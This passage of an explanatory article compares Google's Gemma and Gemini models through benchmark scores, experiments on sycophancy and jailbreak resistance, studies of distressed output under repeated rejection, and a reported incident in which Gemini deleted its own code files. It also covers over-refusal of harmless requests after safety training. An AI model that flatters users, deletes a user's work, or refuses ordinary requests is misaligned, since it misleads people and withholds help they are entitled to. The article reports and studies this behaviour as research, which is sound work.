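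Some companies even disclose their costs. IBM, which scored 95 on the Stanford index, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. But IBM sells mainly to businesses that want assurances about how it built its models. Google also competes for consumers and probably has more to lose by helping rivals copy its best models.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy that benefit the public less. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that reporting a model's risks could make a company more liable for harm.

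### The case for publishing more

Wan and colleagues argue that information about training data is essential for reproducing research and interpreting test results. If a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Google described how it removes such questions from Gemini 2.5's training data, but neither Google nor any other company in the index published how much overlap remained.

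Overlap between training data and test questions also affects comparisons between Gemma and Gemini. If both score well on a mathematics test, they may have learned similar methods from similar rewards, or one may have seen more of the questions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations more easily if Google published the overlap for both families.

Google could also let an independent organisation inspect its training data without publishing the data. The Stanford researchers award a point to developers that name at least one outside organisation with direct access to their training data, and Google did not receive that point. An inspector with access to the Gemma and Gemini post-training data could report how many examples the two sets share without revealing them.

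## Tests that compare Gemma and Gemini directly

Several studies have given Gemma and Gemini the same prompts, and Google staff have trained both families in the same way. Matching results could come from shared post-training, shared pre-training data or the use of a Gemini model as Gemma's teacher. Differences could come from Gemma's smaller size, or from the filters and system prompts around Gemini (system prompts are instructions that a developer adds before the user's message).

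### Skills and stored knowledge

Capability is easiest to compare because *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists both families' scores on the same benchmarks. The table lists some of these benchmarks, ordered by how close Gemma 3 27B's score came to Gemini 2.0 Pro's.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Gemma's score as a share of Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97% |
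| HiddenMath | Competition mathematics | 60.3 | 65.2 | 92% |
| Bird-SQL | Writing database queries | 54.4 | 59.3 | 92% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answering from a supplied document | 74.9 | 82.8 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many subjects | 67.5 | 79.1 | 85% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 64.7 | 66% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10.0 | 44.3 | 23% |

Gemma came close to Gemini on tasks where a model can work out the answer, but fell far behind on tasks where it has to recall facts. Both models scored near the maximum on MATH, which might exaggerate their similarity, but the gap was also small on HiddenMath, where neither was near the maximum. FACTS Grounding and SimpleQA both test factual accuracy, but only FACTS Grounding supplies a document that contains the facts. Gemma did almost as well as Gemini on FACTS Grounding and much worse on SimpleQA.

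The smaller Gemma models help to separate the effect of size from that of training. Gemma 3 4B scored 75.6 on MATH, against 55.6 for Gemma 2 27B, a model almost seven times its size. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the 4B model scored 4.0 and the older model 9.2. Google's newer training therefore more than made up for the difference in size in mathematics, but not in recall. Similarly, Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly equalled 2.0 Pro on MATH (90.9 against 91.8) but not on SimpleQA (29.9 against 44.3). The older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 8.6 on SimpleQA, below Gemma 3 27B, so weak recall seems to be linked to small size rather than to anything particular to Gemma.

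The close mathematics scores are only weak evidence of shared post-training. Rewarding correct answers and training on a capable teacher model's outputs would each raise the scores, and developers outside Google use both methods.

The gap in knowledge also complicates alignment tests. Suppose Google trained both models to admit ignorance half the time when they don't know something. Gemma would answer about 45% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly, and Gemini about 28%. A researcher who counted only wrong answers might conclude that Google had trained Gemini to be more honest.

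Voters on Chatbot Arena saw a much smaller difference between the models. In preliminary results from March 2025, Gemma 3 27B had a rating of 1338, compared with 1380 for Gemini 2.0 Pro, 1357 for 2.0 Flash and 1308 for 2.0 Flash-Lite. The rating formula implies that voters would choose Gemma over Pro about 44% of the time, ignoring ties. But models with similar ratings don't necessarily give similar answers, since voters may like two very different replies equally well.

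*Gemma 4 Technical Report* has no equivalent table. Its benchmark results compare Gemma 4 only with Gemma 3.

### The same training on both families

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), in which Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same methods to four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wanted to make the models less sycophantic (less likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief) and harder to jailbreak.

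Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses the model's own good behaviour as the example to follow:

1. The model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?"
2. The researchers add a misleading cue, such as a user who says they like the answer 5.
3. SFT then trains the model to give its original answer despite the cue.

They compared BCT with three alternatives. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's activations on the altered prompt resemble those on the plain one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Here the better response was the model's answer to the plain prompt, and the worse one was its answer to the altered prompt. The third alternative was SFT on responses written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

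The table shows how often each model resisted the user's wrong suggestion on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Model | No extra training | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on old responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
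| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Before any extra training, Gemma 3 27B chose the user's wrong answer on 32% of the questions and Gemini on 14%. Some of these matches would be accidental, and Gemma would have more of them because it makes more errors. Without a cue, it got 18.6% of the questions wrong and Gemini 9.7%. If those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, accidental agreement would be about 6% for Gemma and 3% for Gemini, which explains only a small part of the gap. The difference in knowledge could matter more than this estimate suggests, because a model may also be easier to sway when its knowledge of the answer is weak.

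BCT helped every model. It improved Gemma 3 27B by 11.7 points and Gemini by 3.2, but Gemini had less room to improve. BCT removed 36% of Gemma 3 27B's sycophantic answers and 23% of Gemini's, so their relative improvements were much closer. ACT removed 38% of Gemma 3 27B's sycophantic answers but had no clear effect on Gemini.

DPO made every Gemma model less sycophantic but nearly doubled Gemini's sycophantic answers, from 14% to 27%. This may be because Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with. When a model resists the cue, its two answers are both good, and training that treats one of them as worse could do damage. Unless the researchers removed such pairs, Gemini would have had the most of them. The Gemma results fit this explanation fairly well, since DPO helped most on Gemma 2 2B, which resisted least at the start, and least on Gemma 2 27B, which resisted most. The reversal may therefore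 be weak evidence about how Google post-trained either family, but testing DPO only on Gemma would have led to the wrong conclusion about Gemini.

The old responses were similarly misleading. SFT on them lowered Gemma 3 27B's ordinary MMLU score from 81.4 to 79.7 and Gemini's from 90.3 to 66.4.

### Resistance to jailbreaks after the same training

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained each model on cases where it had refused a plain harmful request but complied with a disguised version. This time the older responses came from the previous generation, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often attacks from the ClearHarm test succeeded and how often the model answered harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the WildJailbreak test.

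| Training | Successful attacks, Gemma 3 27B | Successful attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmless requests answered, Gemma 3 27B | Harmless requests answered, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 67.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 2.9% | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 52.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 5.6% | 3.5% | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| SFT on old responses | 6.1% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 87.5% |

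All four methods reduced successful attacks on both models. BCT and DPO worked better than ACT on both, and both refused more harmless requests after DPO than after BCT. A researcher with access only to Gemma would have reached the same broad conclusions.

The loss of helpfulness from BCT would have been harder to predict. Gemini went from answering almost all the harmless requests to refusing more than a quarter of them, while Gemma refused about a tenth. The test included only 105 of these requests, but the two models' confidence intervals after BCT don't overlap. Part of the difference arises because the researchers reported the training run with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. Some of the other Gemini runs were slightly less safe but stayed more helpful.

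After SFT on old responses, Gemma refused far more harmless requests than Gemini, which is the opposite pattern. Gemma 2 may have been a more cautious model to learn from. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, Gemma 2 27B answered 74.4% and Gemma 3 27B 93.0%.

ACT's effect on each model varied between tests, so similar results for two models on one test may not mean that they have something in common. On ClearHarm, ACT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma 2 27B from 71.3% to 13.5%, but had a much smaller effect on Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On WildguardTest, a different set of jailbreaks, it roughly halved the success rate on both Gemma 2 27B and Gemini, while Gemma 3 27B improved least.

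The experiment can't show that Gemma and Gemini are unusually alike, because it included no models from other developers. BCT might work just as well on a Llama or Qwen model. The experiment does show some of the ways Google's researchers use Gemma. They tested the idea behind ACT on Gemma 2 2B by copying activations from the plain prompt into the altered one, and used Gemma 3 4B to study how ACT and BCT differ. They then ran the main comparison on Gemini too, rather than assume the Gemma results would carry over.

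### Distress under repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) provides better evidence that Gemma and Gemini resemble each other. The study measured how often models write text that resembles emotional distress. It gave nine models from seven families tasks such as impossible number puzzles, then repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4,000 responses per model for frustration from 0 to 10. A second judge's scores were within one point of Claude's in 78% of the cases checked.

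Across all the tests, 35% of Gemma 3 27B's responses scored 5 or higher, the researchers' threshold for high frustration. In conversations with eight rounds, the share rose above 70%. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, it stayed below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed elevated distress and spirals of self-criticism, in one case apologising for its "frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained coherent, whereas Gemma sometimes became incoherent, writing in capital letters and producing rows of crying emojis.

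The wording of frustrated answers suggests that Gemma is closer to Flash than to Pro. Soligo and colleagues listed the 20 words that most distinguished each model's frustrated answers to number puzzles from its calm ones. Gemma 3 27B's list shares eight words with Flash's, including "struggling", "failures", "reset" and "breath", compared with seven for Gemma 3 12B's and three for Pro's. It shares none with the lists for Claude, GPT-5.2, Grok, Qwen or OLMo, but those models rarely gave frustrated answers, so their lists consist mostly of mathematical terms.

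Size can't explain the distress, because Qwen and OLMo models of about 32 billion parameters did not show it. Size might explain why Gemma became incoherent and Gemini did not. Filters and system prompts are unlikely causes of the distress. Gemma has none unless a user adds them, and a filter around Gemini would be more likely to hide distressed text than to produce it.

To find out whether the frustration came from pre-training, the researchers compared pre-trained (PT) and instruction-tuned (IT) models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They cut off frustrated Gemma conversations partway through a reply, paraphrased the partial reply to remove Gemma's style, and had each model continue. The PT models behaved fairly similarly. From a neutral starting point in a number puzzle, the Gemma PT model became highly frustrated in 2% of its continuations and the Gemma IT model in 6%, while the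 Qwen and OLMo IT models never did. Post-training seems to have made Gemma more prone to frustration and the other two less so.

One weakness of this test is that the earlier turns of each conversation were still in Gemma's own words, which may have made it easier for Gemma's IT model to continue the same way. Even so, the PT model's rate was low, although Gemma 3's pre-training already included distillation from a larger model. If a Gemini teacher passed on the habit, it therefore probably did so mainly during post-training.

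It is much harder to tell whether Gemma learned the behaviour from a Gemini teacher or Google used similar rewards or data for both models, since either would fit the results. The Gemini models in the study were also too new to be obvious candidates for Gemma 3's teacher, and the researchers had no access to Gemini's PT models. When a reader of the online version of *Gemma Needs Help* asked what Google was doing to cause this, Soligo replied that it was hard to determine without training details.

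Another reader suspected that training the models too hard to please people had caused both their sycophancy and their distress. Some of the researchers' additional tests fit this idea. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Okay", frustration stayed low even though the puzzles remained unsolved, so disapproval seems to trigger frustration more than failure does. The models' own earlier replies then make it worse. When the researchers hid those replies, about 14% of responses to the puzzles reached high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the replies were visible.

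*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives further evidence that the tendency is specific to Gemma among open models. It fine-tuned three models on distressed answers while limiting how much of a LoRA add-on could change. Training 15–25% of the add-on made Gemma 3 27B's answers as distressed as training all of it did. For Qwen and OLMo, even 25% was not enough to match the effect of the full add-on.

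### The self-critical Gemini of 2025

Gemini users had noticed something similar before Soligo and colleagues began testing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* collects reports from June to early August 2025 of Gemini insulting itself while working on tasks. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini called itself a fool and deleted the code files it had made. In another case, it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row, according to PC Gamer (2025).

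Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google AI Studio, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said Google was working on a fix. A looping bug would explain why Gemini repeated a sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence insulted Gemini. Soligo and colleagues later drew self-criticism from Gemini 2.5 without looping, so the bug probably made an existing tendency more visible. These reports are much weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because people share the most dramatic conversations and the published accounts don't identify the model version.

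Soligo and colleagues also used DPO to make Gemma less frustrated. Training on just 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses cut the rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. SFT on calm responses did not work. They could not try either method on Gemini. DPO might not work there, since it helped Gemma but harmed Gemini in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy results.

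Google seems to have largely solved Gemma's frustration problem in Gemma 4, by design or by accident. Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, repeated the rejection tests and found much less frustration than in Gemma 3, though slightly more than in other companies' models. When they rewrote Gemma 4's earlier replies to sound upset, its later replies soon became calm, whereas Gemma 3 had continued in the upset tone. They did not know what Google had changed, and they did not test any Gemini model. Soligo and colleagues cite an anecdote from Google's frontier safety report in which Gemini 3 Pro used a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. Running the same test on Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 would show whether the two families improved together.

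### Safety grades and refusals

A small Gemma model scored higher than a large Gemini one on an early safety benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark on 4 December 2024, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The benchmark covers English conversations with malicious or vulnerable users. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Gemma 2 9B received the grade "Very Good" and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good".

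This result doesn't mean that Google trained Gemma more carefully. MLCommons grades a particular configuration, and it tested Gemini through the API with an optional setting turned on. In the French edition, MLCommons listed Gemma 2 9B among the "bare models", which have no outside filters, and graded it "Good". If Gemma 2 9B was as cautious as the 27B version, which refused a quarter of the harmless requests in XSTest, that caution may explain its higher English grade. The MLCommons test consists of risky conversations, so it rewards refusals and doesn't measure how they affect users with harmless requests.

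By the next generation, the order had reversed, at least against jailbreaks. In Irpan and colleagues' tests, before any extra training, attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 27B than against Gemini 2.5 Flash, both on ClearHarm and on WildguardTest (55.5% versus 47.2%). The differences are larger than chance would explain, but small compared with the share of ClearHarm attacks that worked on each model, which was roughly two thirds.

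Gemma 3 also did worse than the Gemma models before and after it. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop jailbreaks against one model from each generation:

| Model | Successful attacks | Responses that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.7% | 68.7% |
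| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and a second, larger judge model confirmed just 74% of the responses that the first had labelled harmful. The models also differ in size, but Irpan and colleagues compared Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at the same size, 27 billion parameters, and also found Gemma 3 easier to attack on both tests.

Mitra suggested that adding image input to Gemma 3 might have disturbed its safety training, but could not rule out a change in the post-training recipe. If images were the cause, Gemini would have no similar setback, because it has accepted images since its first version. A change in priorities is at least as plausible, because more attacks usually succeed against a model that refuses less often. Gemma 3 answers many more harmless requests than Gemma 2, and the Gemini Team was trying to reduce unnecessary refusals at about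 the same time.

Gemini's record has also been uneven, though on a different measure. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored eight Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.77, 2.5 Flash 3.66 and 3.0 Flash 2.64. In both generations where the paper tested Pro and Flash models, Pro was more sycophantic, with 2.5 Pro scoring 4.15 and 3.0 Pro 3.29.

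The results for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 aren't directly comparable, although both models date from 2025 and did worse than their successors. Mitra measured jailbreaks and the Gemini audit measured flattery, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other. Pro's higher sycophancy scores count against the idea that sycophancy causes distress. If it did, Pro should have been at least as distressed as Flash, but Pro's most frustrated responses scored 6 and Flash's scored 7. The difference is small, though, and Pro may have reasoned privately before replying, which could have kept its visible answers calmer.

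Filters remain a problem for anyone who compares refusals through Google's API. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that, of about 200 harmful prompts, the service around Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 19 before the model's own answer could be judged. The OpenAI and Anthropic models listed alongside it had between 0 and 3 prompts blocked. Leaving out the blocked prompts probably removes some of the most dangerous ones, while counting them as refusals attributes the filter's blocks to the model. This choice can shift Gemini's refusal rate by almost ten percentage points, more than the gap between Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on either of Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak tests.
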